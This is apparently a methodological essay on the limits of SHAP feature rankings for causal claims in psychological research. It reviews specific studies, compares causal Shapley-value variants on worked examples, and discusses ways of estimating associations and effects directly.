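In *Explainable machine learning prediction of internet addiction*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 8,824 pupils in grades 1 to 9 at five schools in Chengdu, China. About a third scored above the threshold for internet addiction on a standard questionnaire. Their best model, a variant of a random forest, gave the addicted pupil the higher risk in 85% of test-data pairs of one addicted and one non-addicted pupil. The features with the largest SHAP values were school grade, delinquent behaviour, anxiety, family dysfunction and depression, and higher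 values of each raised the predicted risk.

In their conclusion, Liu and colleagues describe depression, anxiety and family dynamics as "significant factors influencing IA in children" (IA is internet addiction). They recommend better family communication, efforts to reduce anxiety and depression, and help for children in developing empathy and a positive identity. The study's design cannot support the word "influencing". The study is longitudinal according to its title, and the researchers surveyed the schools in four rounds. But as they acknowledge near the end of the paper, the model predicts each pupil's addiction from answers that pupil gave in the same round.

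Liu and colleagues also tested the model on the three later rounds, where it did about as well (84–85% of pairs). This is good evidence that the associations are stable, but it doesn't show their direction, because the association with anxiety would be just as stable if heavy internet use made children anxious. They discuss research suggesting that internet addiction and mental health affect each other, and propose that future studies use earlier answers to predict later addiction. That would be a much better use of the four rounds.

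The top-ranked feature, school grade, is a useful predictor but not a mechanism. By the paper's counts, 17% of third-graders and 60% of ninth-graders met the threshold for addiction. School grade itself doesn't do anything to a child's mind. It stands for whatever changes as children grow up, from the amount of homework to whether they own a phone, and the ranking doesn't show which of these matters.

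The third study, *Understanding the impact of sisu on workforce and well-being* (Khan, Kauttonen and colleagues, 2024), uses bolder language with weaker data. It examines sisu, a Finnish word for determination in adversity. Its questionnaire divides sisu into beneficial traits, such as perseverance, and harmful ones, such as pushing oneself too hard. The researchers surveyed 455 people and used CatBoost, a gradient boosting program, to predict wellbeing, health and work performance from the sisu scores, age, gender, education and two written answers that raters had coded as positive or negative.

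The models explained 30% of the variance in wellbeing, 14% in health and 10% in work performance. In the SHAP plots, beneficial sisu generally went with better outcomes and harmful sisu with worse ones. Section headings in the paper present these associations as causal, for example that beneficial sisu "enhances" wellbeing and that it and a positive outlook "boost" work performance. The paper explicitly warns about causality only when discussing the small differences between men and women. Its conclusion words the main hypothesis more cautiously, stating that beneficial sisu is "associated with" better outcomes, and the data give some support to that.

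One of the written answers described how people felt about their working lives. Raters coded it as positive if it expressed contentment, happiness or satisfaction, and the model used this coding to predict wellbeing. The answer would predict wellbeing even if a positive outlook had no effect, because it partly measures wellbeing. The other answer was about when people would give up, and Khan and colleagues treat it as a measure of mental resilience. But raters also counted detail as a positive sign, so it may partly measure how much effort people put into the survey.

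Khan and colleagues trained a model to predict which of several levels of life satisfaction a person had chosen. It was right for 56.5% of the 455 people, while always guessing the most common level was right for 56.0%, a difference of two people. They reply that their aim was insight into the predictors, not accuracy. But if a model predicts satisfaction barely better than that guess, explaining its predictions can't reveal much about satisfaction.

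Their account of education shows how easy it is to come up with an explanation after seeing a SHAP plot. In one analysis, more education went with lower predicted work performance, and they suggest that theoretical knowledge may not translate into practical skills. In another analysis of the same outcome, more education went with the highest level of performance, and they attribute this to accumulated skills and knowledge. Either explanation might be true, but neither result is evidence for its explanation, because the opposite result could have been explained too.

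### Would the ranking have looked different?

A researcher can apply one test to any such claim: if the hypothesis were false, would the ranking have looked different? Bayes' rule makes the test precise. For a hypothesis $H$ and a rival $R$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{ranking})}{P(R \mid \text{ranking})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(\text{ranking} \mid H)}{P(\text{ranking} \mid R)}$$

If the ranking is equally likely under $H$ and $R$, the last fraction is 1 and the ranking doesn't change their relative odds, however well it fits $H$.

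Wang proposes a similar standard for claims that a language model has explained a human decision. Researchers should say exactly what they claim to have explained, such as which information a person attended to, and show that their evidence distinguishes this explanation from weaker ones that would also predict the choice. The same standard is reasonable for SHAP, and the table applies it to the three studies.

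| Study | Hypothesis | Rival that predicts a similar ranking | Evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Low belonging makes students dissatisfied | Students who are unhappy for other reasons feel that they don't belong | Whether changes in belonging come before changes in satisfaction |
| Liu and colleagues | Anxiety leads children to addictive internet use | Heavy internet use makes children anxious | Whether anxiety predicts later addiction among children not yet addicted |
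| Khan and colleagues | Perseverance improves wellbeing | People who feel well rate their own perseverance more highly | Ratings of perseverance by colleagues, or behaviour on a difficult task |

None of the three rankings is more likely under its hypothesis than under these rivals. The evidence in the last column would be more likely under one hypothesis than the other, though it wouldn't settle every question. For example, a common cause could also make anxiety appear before addiction.

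A ranking is more useful when the rival hypotheses predict different rankings. Suppose people who use their phones late in the evening fall asleep later, and the question is whether the light or the content keeps them awake. Screen brightness should help predict when they fall asleep if the light is responsible, and what they watched or read should help if the content is. If phones recorded both accurately, and a model that predicted well relied heavily on content and hardly at all on brightness, that would count against the light hypothesis. The same ranking would be much weaker evidence if the content data came from the phone but the brightness data came from people's memories, or if almost everyone used the same brightness.

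Hu and colleagues' comparison of models with different numbers of features does test one modest hypothesis, that belonging and emotion regulation hold all the useful information about life satisfaction. If they did, a model with only these two top-ranked features should have done as well as the one with 12, but it did substantially worse. This counts against a purely two-factor account of the prediction, but the evidence is the loss of accuracy, not the SHAP values.

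Surprisingly low SHAP importance can also be a reason to reconsider a theory. Vowels suggests that if a variable long thought important adds almost nothing to the prediction, researchers might ask whether it belongs in the theory. They should first check that its contribution hasn't been credited to other features and that the questionnaire measures it well.

### The case for starting with prediction

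Predictive models can still be useful to psychologists, even though rankings are such weak evidence for mechanisms. Yarkoni and Westfall argue that psychologists should make more use of them, because the field has produced many intricate theories that predict behaviour poorly. They say researchers rarely check how well their theories predict, because they judge a model by how well it fits the sample they used to build it. For example, a regression with 50 people and 20 uncorrelated predictors, each with a correlation of 0.1 with the outcome, will on average appear to explain 45% of the variance, but it will explain only 2% for new people.

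All three studies above tested their models on people left out of the fitting, which is better practice than much of psychology has followed. Those tests also show how little the life satisfaction model in the sisu study had learned. *Putting Psychology to the Test* makes the related complaint that psychologists can use standard evaluation methods for years without their data ever correcting basic misunderstandings of those methods.

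Flexible models can also describe associations more accurately than the linear regressions that psychologists usually fit. Vowels repeats a demonstration by Lundberg and colleagues in which the outcome depends on two features and a third is irrelevant. As the outcome's relationship with one of the two relevant features became more curved, logistic regression gave more and more weight to the irrelevant feature, while its SHAP values in an XGBoost model stayed near zero. However, logistic regression predicted better when the relationship was close to linear. This is a reason to use SHAP with a flexible model when a researcher is looking for leads and doesn't know the shape of the relationships.

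Yarkoni and Westfall get much of their insight from comparing models instead of ranking features. If random forests predict better than ordinary regression, the data may contain interactions or curved relationships. If the lasso, which drops weak predictors, beats a method that keeps them all, a few strong influences may matter more than many weak ones. Researchers can also leave out a whole group of features and see how much accuracy falls. In a study of teenage binge drinking that Yarkoni and Westfall describe, personal history alone predicted much better than biological measures, which added only a little. Comparing whole groups also avoids having to divide credit among overlapping questions.

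Sometimes prediction answers the research question directly. In a study of over 58,000 Facebook users, models predicted personality traits from the pages people had liked. The correlations between predicted and measured traits ranged from 0.29 for conscientiousness to 0.43 for openness to experience. The question was whether someone could infer personality from a public profile, so the models' accuracy answered it without any claim about causes.

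In another of their examples, 20 people studied a set of faces and later looked at old and new faces in a brain scanner. A model could use the scans to predict with up to 90% accuracy whether people thought they had seen a face before, but it could not consistently predict whether they really had. Success at the second task would have supported the hypothesis that the brain keeps a trace of true events that people can't report. The failure is weaker evidence against that hypothesis, because a study of only 20 people could have missed a faint trace.

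Yarkoni and Westfall argue that more attention to prediction now will lead to better explanations later, but they don't think prediction can replace experiments, which they still regard as the gold standard for causal conclusions. *The Integration of Explanation and Prediction in Behavioral Science* recommends combining systematic experiments with flexible predictive models and tools for interpreting them. Experiments often establish that a factor has some effect, but not how large the effect is or how the factor combines with others. Predictive models learn such combinations, though what they learn may not reflect causes or hold under new conditions.

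### Advice for psychologists

Correlated features are the main concern in the methodological guides for psychologists. In *Interpretable machine learning for psychological research*, Henninger, Debelak and colleagues (2025) use simulated examples to show how correlated features distort a feature's apparent relevance and the apparent shape of its effect. The examples also show when interpretation methods detect or miss an interaction. The paper proposes a way to make reading plots less subjective, and concludes that these methods can help describe complex psychological relationships if researchers examine the methods critically. This is a more limited use than explaining what causes those relationships.

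*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Handbook for Psychologists* (Lavelle-Hill, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reviews eight families of methods, including SHAP and LIME, and uses a simulation to show how the methods behave when predictors overlap strongly. Lavelle-Hill and colleagues caution that establishing which predictors matter is less straightforward in a machine learning model than in traditional statistics, and that there is less agreement about how to do it.

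Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) used a simulation from outside psychology to compare estimated importance rankings with the true ones over 500 runs. The rankings were reliable only when the features were independent, and agreement fell sharply when they were even mildly correlated. The size of the drop depends on how a simulation defines true importance, but mild correlations are hard to avoid in psychology. Yarkoni and Westfall point out that most variables in the field probably have many small links with one another, which Paul Meehl called the "crud factor".

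Because equally accurate models can rank features differently, Yarkoni and Westfall see value in comparing several very different types of model before trusting any one interpretation. Hu and colleagues could have made such a comparison. Their three best models scored 0.813, 0.812 and 0.810 on the same measure of accuracy, and they chose the third because its performance varied least with the number of features. They report SHAP values only for that model, so readers can't tell whether school belonging would have ranked first by as wide a margin in the other two.

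Better reporting would make some of these problems visible. *Ensuring Transparency and Trust in Supervised-Machine-Learning Studies* finds that psychologists report machine learning studies inconsistently, and it provides a checklist that runs from data collection to interpretation and code sharing. A study that uses SHAP to discuss constructs would benefit most from also reporting the wording of the questions behind each feature, an estimate of how much random error each score contains, and the combined bar for items that measure the same thing. Before treating a feature called "feelings" as a cause of wellbeing, for instance, a reader could then see that it consists of answers about being happy at work.

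## Can causal knowledge be built into Shapley values?

Researchers can build causal knowledge into Shapley values by changing the value function, the orders in which features are added, or both. Unlike ordinary SHAP values, the new values can differ between two processes that produce the same data. But the researcher has to supply or assume the causal knowledge. The new values also still divide credit among the features, and a feature's share generally differs from the effect of changing that feature.

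Some of these methods explain a model's prediction, using causal relations among the features. Others explain the real outcome.

### Setting a feature and letting the others respond

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced, explain a prediction. They keep Shapley's formula but use the value function

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Janzing and colleagues wrote marginal SHAP in a similar way, but they meant an intervention on the program's inputs. Here the intervention is on the real features, so it also changes any features they affect, but not the causes of the features being set.

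The earlier chain ($X_1 \to X_2 \to Y$) and fork ($X_1 \leftarrow X_2 \to Y$) produce identical data and have the same best predictor, $0.5\,X_2$. For a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, the prediction is 0.4, compared with an average prediction of 0.

In the chain, setting $X_1$ to 1 raises $X_2$ to 0.8 on average, so the expected prediction is 0.4. Setting $X_2$ to 0.8, or setting both features, also gives 0.4. Whichever feature comes first gets 0.4 and the other gets 0, so each has a causal Shapley value of 0.2. In the fork, setting $X_1$ doesn't change $X_2$, so $X_1$ gets 0 in both orders and $X_2$ gets 0.4.

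| | Chain: $X_1$ | Chain: $X_2$ | Fork: $X_1$ | Fork: $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Causal Shapley | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average change in $Y$ from setting only this feature | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Causal Shapley values now distinguish the two processes. In the chain, however, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each get only half of their total effect. No additive method could give both features their full effect, because each has a total effect of 0.4 and the amount to divide is also 0.4. When one feature acts through another, their total effects overlap, so values that add up to the prediction can't all be total effects.

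### Direct and indirect contributions

Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution into a direct and an indirect part. Suppose the features in $S$ have already been set, feature $i$ comes next, and $R$ contains the features that remain. Then

$$\text{direct} = E\bigl[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)\bigr] - v(S)$$

$$\text{indirect} = E\bigl[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S, x_i)\bigr] - E\bigl[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)\bigr]$$

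Causal Shapley values split a feature's effect on the prediction into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the prediction when the model receives the new value of feature $i$ but the distribution of the remaining features stays the same. The indirect part is the further change when the new value alters that distribution. Averaged over all feature orders, the two parts add up to the causal Shapley value. Marginal SHAP has no indirect part.

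In the chain above, the value of $X_1$ is entirely indirect and the value of $X_2$ is entirely direct. If the predictor were $0.3\,X_1 + 0.5\,X_2$, the value of $X_1$ would be 0.3 direct and 0.2 indirect. Setting $X_1$ to 1 would raise the prediction by 0.7, of which 0.3 is direct and 0.4 goes through $X_2$. The split recovers the full direct effect of $X_1$ but only half of its indirect effect, because $X_1$ shares the credit for the indirect effect with $X_2$.

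### Restricting the orders, or crediting the arrows

Asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier method, use the same value function as conditional SHAP but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the chain, the only permitted order is $X_1$ then $X_2$, so $X_1$ gets 0.4, which matches its total effect. $X_2$ gets 0, even though setting $X_2$ would change the outcome just as much.

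Heskes and colleagues point out that asymmetric Shapley values can change abruptly when an analyst adds a causal arrow with zero strength. Suppose a model computes the exclusive-or of two fair coins, and its output is 1. Ordinary Shapley values give each coin 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first coin comes before the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, although neither coin affects the other. Causal Shapley values remain at 1/4 each. Heskes and colleagues still see a case for the asymmetric approach when events have a clear order in time, because people often give most of the credit or blame to the root cause.

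The Shapley flow method gives credit to the arrows of the graph instead of the features. In the chain, the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ and the arrow from $X_2$ to the prediction each get 0.4. Since both arrows lie on the same route, the 0.4 doesn't have to be divided between a cause and its mediator. But the method requires a full causal graph and, as Lee and colleagues note, assumes there are no unobserved confounders.

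### How much of the graph an analyst must supply

Causal Shapley values don't require a full causal graph. Heskes and colleagues ask the analyst to sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order. For each group, the analyst must also say whether its features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another.

That last judgement can determine whether a feature gets any credit. Suppose a model takes obesity and sleep apnoea as inputs but uses only apnoea to predict hours of sleep. If a genetic predisposition causes both conditions and neither affects the other, obesity gets a causal Shapley value of zero. If obesity and apnoea make each other worse, obesity gets some of the credit. The original form of asymmetric Shapley values gives obesity some of the credit in both cases.

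Heskes and colleagues tried causal Shapley values on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. in 2011 and 2012. They trained XGBoost on the date, the season and four weather variables, and specified that the date and season could affect the weather. Two days, one in October and one in December, had almost the same temperature (about 13 °C) and similar predicted rentals (6,117 and 6,241). Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions mainly to temperature. Asymmetric Shapley values put heavy emphasis on the season. Causal Shapley values gave credit to both temperature and season, so they reflected that 13 °C is warm for December and cool for October.

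These explanations seem sensible, but the test has no correct answer to compare them with. It shows that the method uses the causal order the analyst supplies, and that order was hardly in doubt here. The results would look just as coherent if the order were questionable. If the true process were the chain and an analyst specified the fork, $X_1$ would get 0, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from the data.

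### From the prediction to the outcome

A model's prediction responds to every feature the model uses, including consequences of the outcome. do-Shapley values address this by replacing the prediction with the outcome itself:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

In the chain and the fork, this gives the same numbers as causal Shapley values. The two methods differ in the earlier example where stress raises depression and depression raises the number of sick days. For someone one standard deviation above average on both features, the values are:

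| Method | Stress | Sick days |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| Causal Shapley | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| do-Shapley | 0.50 | 0 |

Causal Shapley values give sick days most of the credit because changing the number of sick days would change the prediction. do-Shapley gives them none because changing that number would not change the person's depression. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* proves in general that a variable gets a do-Shapley value of zero if it does not directly or indirectly cause the outcome.

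The do-Shapley values in the table add up to 0.50, although the model predicts 0.97 for this person. The number of sick days is good evidence that the person is depressed, and do-Shapley excludes evidence of that kind. Do-Shapley therefore suits questions about causes but not about why the model made its prediction.

### Computing and identifying do-Shapley values

do-Shapley requires the full causal graph. Every $v(S)$ must also be identifiable, meaning that the graph and the distribution of the data together determine its value. The earlier subscription example would fail this condition even with the correct graph, because the customer's need for the product is a hidden confounder.

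The calculation was also impractical at first. Each subset of features could need its own formula for turning observational data into an interventional average, and separate models to estimate the terms in that formula. The researchers who proposed do-Shapley in 2022 said they knew of no suitable general estimator.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations* replaces the separate formulas with one trained model of the whole process. The analyst draws the causal graph, and a flexible model learns to generate each variable from its direct causes plus noise. To calculate $v(S)$, the software fixes the features in $S$, generates everything downstream of them and averages the outcome. In the paper's salary example, giving someone a degree can change their seniority but not their age. With conditional SHAP, learning that someone has a degree also changes their expected age.

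The trained model need not match the real mechanisms for the answer to be right, as long as the graph is correct, the quantity is identifiable, and the model reproduces the distribution of the data exactly. A model trained on a finite sample can only approximate that distribution.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) reduced the remaining work by finding subsets that must have the same value. If someone sets $X_2$ in the chain, also setting $X_1$ makes no difference to $Y$, because $X_1$ acts only through $X_2$. In a chain of 30 features, only the last one set matters, so there are 31 distinct values to calculate instead of more than a billion. But this method doesn't reduce the work if every feature has its own arrow to the outcome.

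When there are too many distinct values to compute them all, their estimator samples as many as the computing budget allows. As the budget approaches the total number of distinct values, the estimator's error can be several orders of magnitude smaller than that of earlier estimators. They measured the error against exact do-Shapley values for causal models learned from data. These tests show that the calculation is accurate for a given causal model, but not that the model is correct.

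Witter and colleagues also proved that if the effect of setting each feature on its own is identifiable, so is the effect of setting any combination of them. With 30 features, an analyst therefore needs only 30 checks, made before any training, to find out whether the analysis can go ahead.

They describe do-Shapley as isolating a feature's total causal effect and suggest that it supports statements such as "High family income increased acceptance probability by 10%". This is wrong in general. In the chain, $X_1$ has a do-Shapley value of 0.2, but setting it to 1 raises the outcome by 0.4. If family income worked partly through tutoring, do-Shapley would likewise credit some of income's effect to tutoring.

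### Removing collider bias without requiring a causal effect

Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley for a different purpose. In a diagnostic problem, the features are often effects of the outcome, so do-Shapley can give them all zero. In the breakfast example, it gives zero both to breakfast, which has no connection with diabetes, and to blood glucose, which is an effect of diabetes and clearly informative about it.

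cc-Shapley (short for causal context Shapley) treats the feature under study differently from the features already known, which form its context. It observes the first and sets the others:

$$\phi_{cc}(X_i) = \sum_{S} w_S \Bigl( E\bigl[Y \mid X_i,\, do(S)\bigr] - E\bigl[Y \mid do(S)\bigr] \Bigr)$$

The sum runs over the subsets that leave out $X_i$, and $w_S$ is the usual Shapley weight. Setting a collider, unlike observing it, does not create an association between its causes. Breakfast therefore gets a value of zero, while glucose still receives credit. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature with no open path to the outcome in the graph always gets zero.

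Causal Shapley values, by contrast, give a large breakfast a negative value in this example. Martin and Haufe call that result false. It would be false if read as a claim about diabetes, but it correctly describes the model's prediction, which would fall if someone entered a larger breakfast.

cc-Shapley has a causal name but doesn't measure causal effects. In the sick-days example, it gives 0.50 to stress and 0.68 to sick days, which have no effect on depression. In both the chain and the fork, it gives $X_1$ a value of 0.2. On its own, observing $X_1 = 1$ raises the expected outcome by 0.4 in either process, and it adds nothing once someone has set $X_2$. The method removes one source of misleading association and leaves confounding in place. Its values also need not add up to the prediction.

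Martin and Haufe tested part of the method on 3,000 random linear processes with eight features each. They compared a feature's regression coefficient on its own with its coefficient when one other variable was observed or set. When that variable acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, but setting it did not. The conditions suited the version of LiNGAM they used to learn the graphs, because the relationships were linear, the noise was not normally distributed and there were no hidden confounders.

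When applied to the protein measurements mentioned earlier, with a known causal graph, cc-Shapley preserved the slight positive association between PKC and the target protein, which ordinary Shapley values had obscured. Ordinary Shapley values for another protein, P38, were negative in some cells with high P38 levels, while cc-Shapley values again stayed closer to the simple association.

This fits the theory, but closeness to the simple association is a limited test, because a researcher could calculate that association without a causal graph. The method is more useful when features interact, since it still considers them together. However, it takes a lot of computation because it needs two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a context, and Martin and Haufe did not study faster approximations.

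### Learning the graph from the same data

A researcher without a causal graph may want software to find one. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the PC algorithm, which infers the graph's arrows from patterns of independence, with the IDA algorithm, which estimates their strength. The method calculates values much like causal Shapley values, multiplies each by the feature's share of the estimated total effects, and rescales the results to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

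The PC algorithm cannot distinguish the chain from the fork because both imply the same independences. When several graphs remain possible, IDA lists the effect each one implies, which for $X_1$ gives 0.4 and 0. Causal SHAP uses average effects for the arrows, which here would give an intermediate result that is correct for neither process.

The rescaling is a more serious problem, because it can reverse the signs of the attributions. Suppose two independent features, each with mean 0, have true effects of 1 and 3, and the model has learned both correctly. For someone with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -0.5$, the ordinary SHAP values are 2 and −1.5, which add up to 0.5. The features account for 1/4 and 3/4 of the total effects, so the weighted values are 0.5 and −1.125, with a sum of −0.625. To restore the sum of 0.5, the method multiplies both by −0.8. The final values are −0.4 and 0.9, so the feature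 that raised the prediction now appears to lower it, and vice versa.

Ng and colleagues report that Causal SHAP gave lower scores to features that were merely correlated with the target, in both synthetic and real data. This is plausible because Causal SHAP gives a weight of zero to features with no estimated effect. Features that do have effects could still get scores with reversed signs. Causal Shapley values with the same learned graph would avoid the reversal, though any errors in the graph would still affect them.

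### Explaining a single event

do-Shapley values average over everything that nobody measured. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022), which deals with changes in the performance figures of computer systems, argues that explaining one observed figure requires holding those unmeasured conditions at whatever they were at the time.

Lee and colleagues show why this matters with an invented example about students. Half of them have good study habits, and those students also sleep well before the exam. Good sleep helps some students with poor habits do well, but makes no difference to those with good habits. A student who slept well and got a high score must have good habits, so sleep did not contribute to her result. But do-Shapley still gives her sleep a value of 0.125, because good sleep helps on average.

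Their alternative, the counterfactual Shapley value, compares what happened with what would have happened to the same student. For a set of features $Z$, it uses

$$E\bigl[\,Y - Y_{Z \leftarrow Z'} \mid x, y\,\bigr]$$

where $Z'$ is drawn at random from the population and $Y_{Z \leftarrow Z'}$ is what this student's outcome would have been with those values. The student's sleep then gets zero.

This question is harder to answer from data. Suppose a trader tosses a coin to decide whether to buy a share or bet against it, and the price then rises or falls with equal probability. The trader buys, the price rises and the trade makes a profit. The opposite bet would have lost money, so the decision helps to explain the profit. Now suppose instead that the coin doesn't affect the trade, which makes a profit half the time anyway. If nobody records the price, the two processes produce the same data,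 and even an experiment that set the result of the coin toss would not distinguish them. The coin's average effect and do-Shapley value are zero in both processes, but its counterfactual value is positive in the first and zero in the second.

Lee and colleagues generalise this in their Explanatory Impossibility Theorem, which states that, for yes-or-no variables, observational data alone give no information about any counterfactual Shapley value. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong. When there is only one feature, and both it and the outcome are "yes", the value is the probability that a random person has a "no" on the feature, multiplied by the probability that the outcome would have been "no" if the feature had been "no". The data give the first probability, and the value cannot exceed it. But without causal assumptions, the second could be anything from 0 to 1, so the data cannot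 show whether the feature mattered at all.

The theorem doesn't rule out do-Shapley values. They concern averages, and a correct graph can make them identifiable. Even a correct graph may not make counterfactual values identifiable, as the trader example shows. Lee and colleagues therefore propose reporting a range. They fit two causal models that match the graph and the data, one to minimize the value and the other to maximize it.

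The researchers tested the approach on image classifiers, using processes they had built themselves. In one test, the colour of a handwritten digit was related to which digit it was, except that every zero was white. Counterfactual values correctly gave colour no credit for the classification of zeros, while interventional values gave it some. This supports the method when the process is known, which it rarely is outside such tests.

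Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, apply these values to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. They can replay an episode with different actions, which a psychologist can't do with a person's life, but they still have to assume that the randomness that follows one action is independent of the randomness that would have followed another. For the trader, this would mean that the opposite bet had a 50% chance of making a profit. The assumption gives a definite answer, but the data on the coin and the profit could not show whether it was true.

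### Why not estimate the effects directly?

Anyone who knows the causal graph well enough to calculate do-Shapley values could use it to estimate effects without Shapley's formula. Witter and colleagues show that do-Shapley values are identifiable exactly when the effect of setting each feature on its own is identifiable, so a researcher who can identify do-Shapley values can always identify those individual effects too. In the chain, direct estimation gives the effect of $X_1$ as 0.4, which is the number someone needs when deciding whether to change $X_1$.

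Witter and colleagues reply that single effects don't describe how features work in combination, and that there are too many combinations to report one by one. Lee and colleagues give an example in which single effects explain nothing. It is raining, the sprinkler is on and the grass is wet. Removing either one alone would leave the grass wet, so each has an effect of zero when the other is present. Yet together they explain why the grass is wet. If the baseline is a dry day with the sprinkler off, Shapley's formula gives each half the credit.

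Researchers can therefore use attribution to answer a different question, how to divide responsibility for an outcome among several causes, but the result omits information that matters for action. Suppose a forest fire needs both lightning and dry wood. Compared with a day that has neither, Shapley's formula again gives each half the credit. Yet removing either cause would have prevented the fire, whereas turning off the sprinkler would not have kept the grass dry. With two causes, a researcher can easily show this difference by reporting the effect of removing each one and of removing both. With thirty, a researcher may need a summary, and do-Shapley is a reasonable one if the graph is sound. To claim what would happen if a particular feature changed, it is better to estimate that effect directly, because the estimate rests on the same causal assumptions and does not assign part of the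 effect to other features.

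## When can SHAP support a claim about the process, and what should replace it when it cannot?

SHAP values can support a causal claim about the process behind the data if researchers assigned the features independently at random and the model predicts accurately. Few datasets outside experiments meet these conditions. With other data, it is better to decide first whether the claim is about an association, a causal effect or a mechanism, and then choose a method that estimates it.

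### Estimating an association

*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) describes how to get from a question about a population to an answer with error bounds. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know how students' language skills relate to their maths skills. The data come from Portuguese schools and cover 32 attributes, including grades in Portuguese and maths on a scale from 0 to 20.

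The researcher first writes the question as a quantity: the expected maths grade $Y$ of students whose Portuguese grade $X_p$ is $a$. The next step is to check that a perfect predictor could answer it. If a model minimises squared error, the perfect predictor is $m(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, which uses all the features. Averaging it over students with Portuguese grade $a$ gives the required quantity:

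$$E[Y \mid X_p = a] = E\bigl[m(X) \mid X_p = a\bigr]$$

A question about how widely maths grades vary would fail this check, because $m$ gives only averages.

The third step applies the same averaging to the fitted model, which produces a conditional partial dependence plot. If the fitted model is close to $m$, the plot will be close to the correct answer. The researcher in the example uses a neural network with a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a linear regression on the Portuguese grade alone.

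The fourth step is to estimate the averages from a limited number of students. Some grades were rare, so the researcher adds six copies of each student, with the Portuguese grade moved up or down by 1, 2 or 3 points. This assumes that grades are noisy by about that much. The expected maths grade depends strongly on the Portuguese grade only between 8 and 17.

Finally, the researcher calculates confidence intervals by resampling the data and refitting the network. The intervals are narrow between 8 and 17 and wide elsewhere. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network, not from the number of students in the averages. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that these intervals need a strong, untestable assumption that the learning algorithm finds $m$ on average. Refitting can't reveal an error that all the refitted models share.

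For this question, the researcher could also have averaged the actual maths grades at each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend using a model mainly when the features are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or known only later. They advise against using one when a simpler calculation is more reliable.

They also match existing methods to questions about the population:

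| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| What outcome should we expect if we know only this feature? | Conditional partial dependence |
| How much worse are predictions without this feature? | Conditional feature importance, which shuffles the feature among otherwise similar cases |
| What is the feature's share of predictive accuracy, averaged over sets of other features? | SAGE |
| What is the feature's share of one person's expected outcome, averaged in the same way? | Conditional SHAP |

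So conditional SHAP values describe the population if the model is close to the best predictor, but few researchers set out to answer the question in the last row. Marginal SHAP is not on the list because it can use unrealistic combinations of features, which Freiesleben and colleagues consider unsuitable for learning about the world.

Anyone claiming an association also needs to name the population it applies to. In the kidney disease simulation by Carriero and colleagues, age raises the risk of kidney disease, and both make people more likely to be in hospital. Among the simulated hospital patients, older people had a lower risk, and the SHAP plot showed this correctly. The finding would hold for patients in that hospital but not for the general population.

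### Evidence that links the model to the phenomenon

Even a precise estimate of an association doesn't tell us what the association reflects. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to explain "link uncertainty". Sullivan argues that link uncertainty limits what scientists can learn from a model more than the model's complexity does, and compares three neural networks whose inner workings are equally hard to see.

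The first network identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is evidence of cancer, so they can learn from the visual patterns the network finds, at least for white skin, which most of its training photographs show.

The second network predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, having had a test does little to distinguish the patients who will develop it. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.

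The third network predicts from photographs on dating sites whether someone is gay. Given five photographs of each person, it correctly identified which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation and facial features. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

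*Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) describes Sullivan's argument as an analogy between machine learning models and scientific toy models. Both kinds of model show only how a phenomenon could come about until researchers reduce the link uncertainty.

If Sullivan is right, SHAP addresses the less important problem. It makes a model's behaviour easier to see but adds no evidence about why the features predict the outcome. It can still help a researcher notice a weak link between the model and the process. For example, if test orders had the largest SHAP values in a model of disease, the researcher would have good reason to suspect that the model was tracking doctors' decisions.

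### Features assigned at random

In a vignette experiment, participants respond to short descriptions whose details the researcher varies at random. Suppose participants imagine giving a talk. One coin toss decides whether the description mentions a small or a large audience, and another decides whether the talk will be graded. Participants rate how anxious they would feel from 0 to 100. A model then learns the exact average rating for each description.

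| Description | Average rating | SHAP value of audience size |
|---|---|---|
| Small audience, not graded | 20 | −7.5 |
| Large audience, not graded | 30 | +7.5 |
| Small audience, graded | 40 | −12.5 |
| Large audience, graded | 70 | +12.5 |

A large audience raises the rating by 10 points if the talk is not graded and by 30 if it is, so its average effect is 20. The mean SHAP value of audience size is +10 for a large audience and −10 for a small one. The difference is also 20, despite the interaction.

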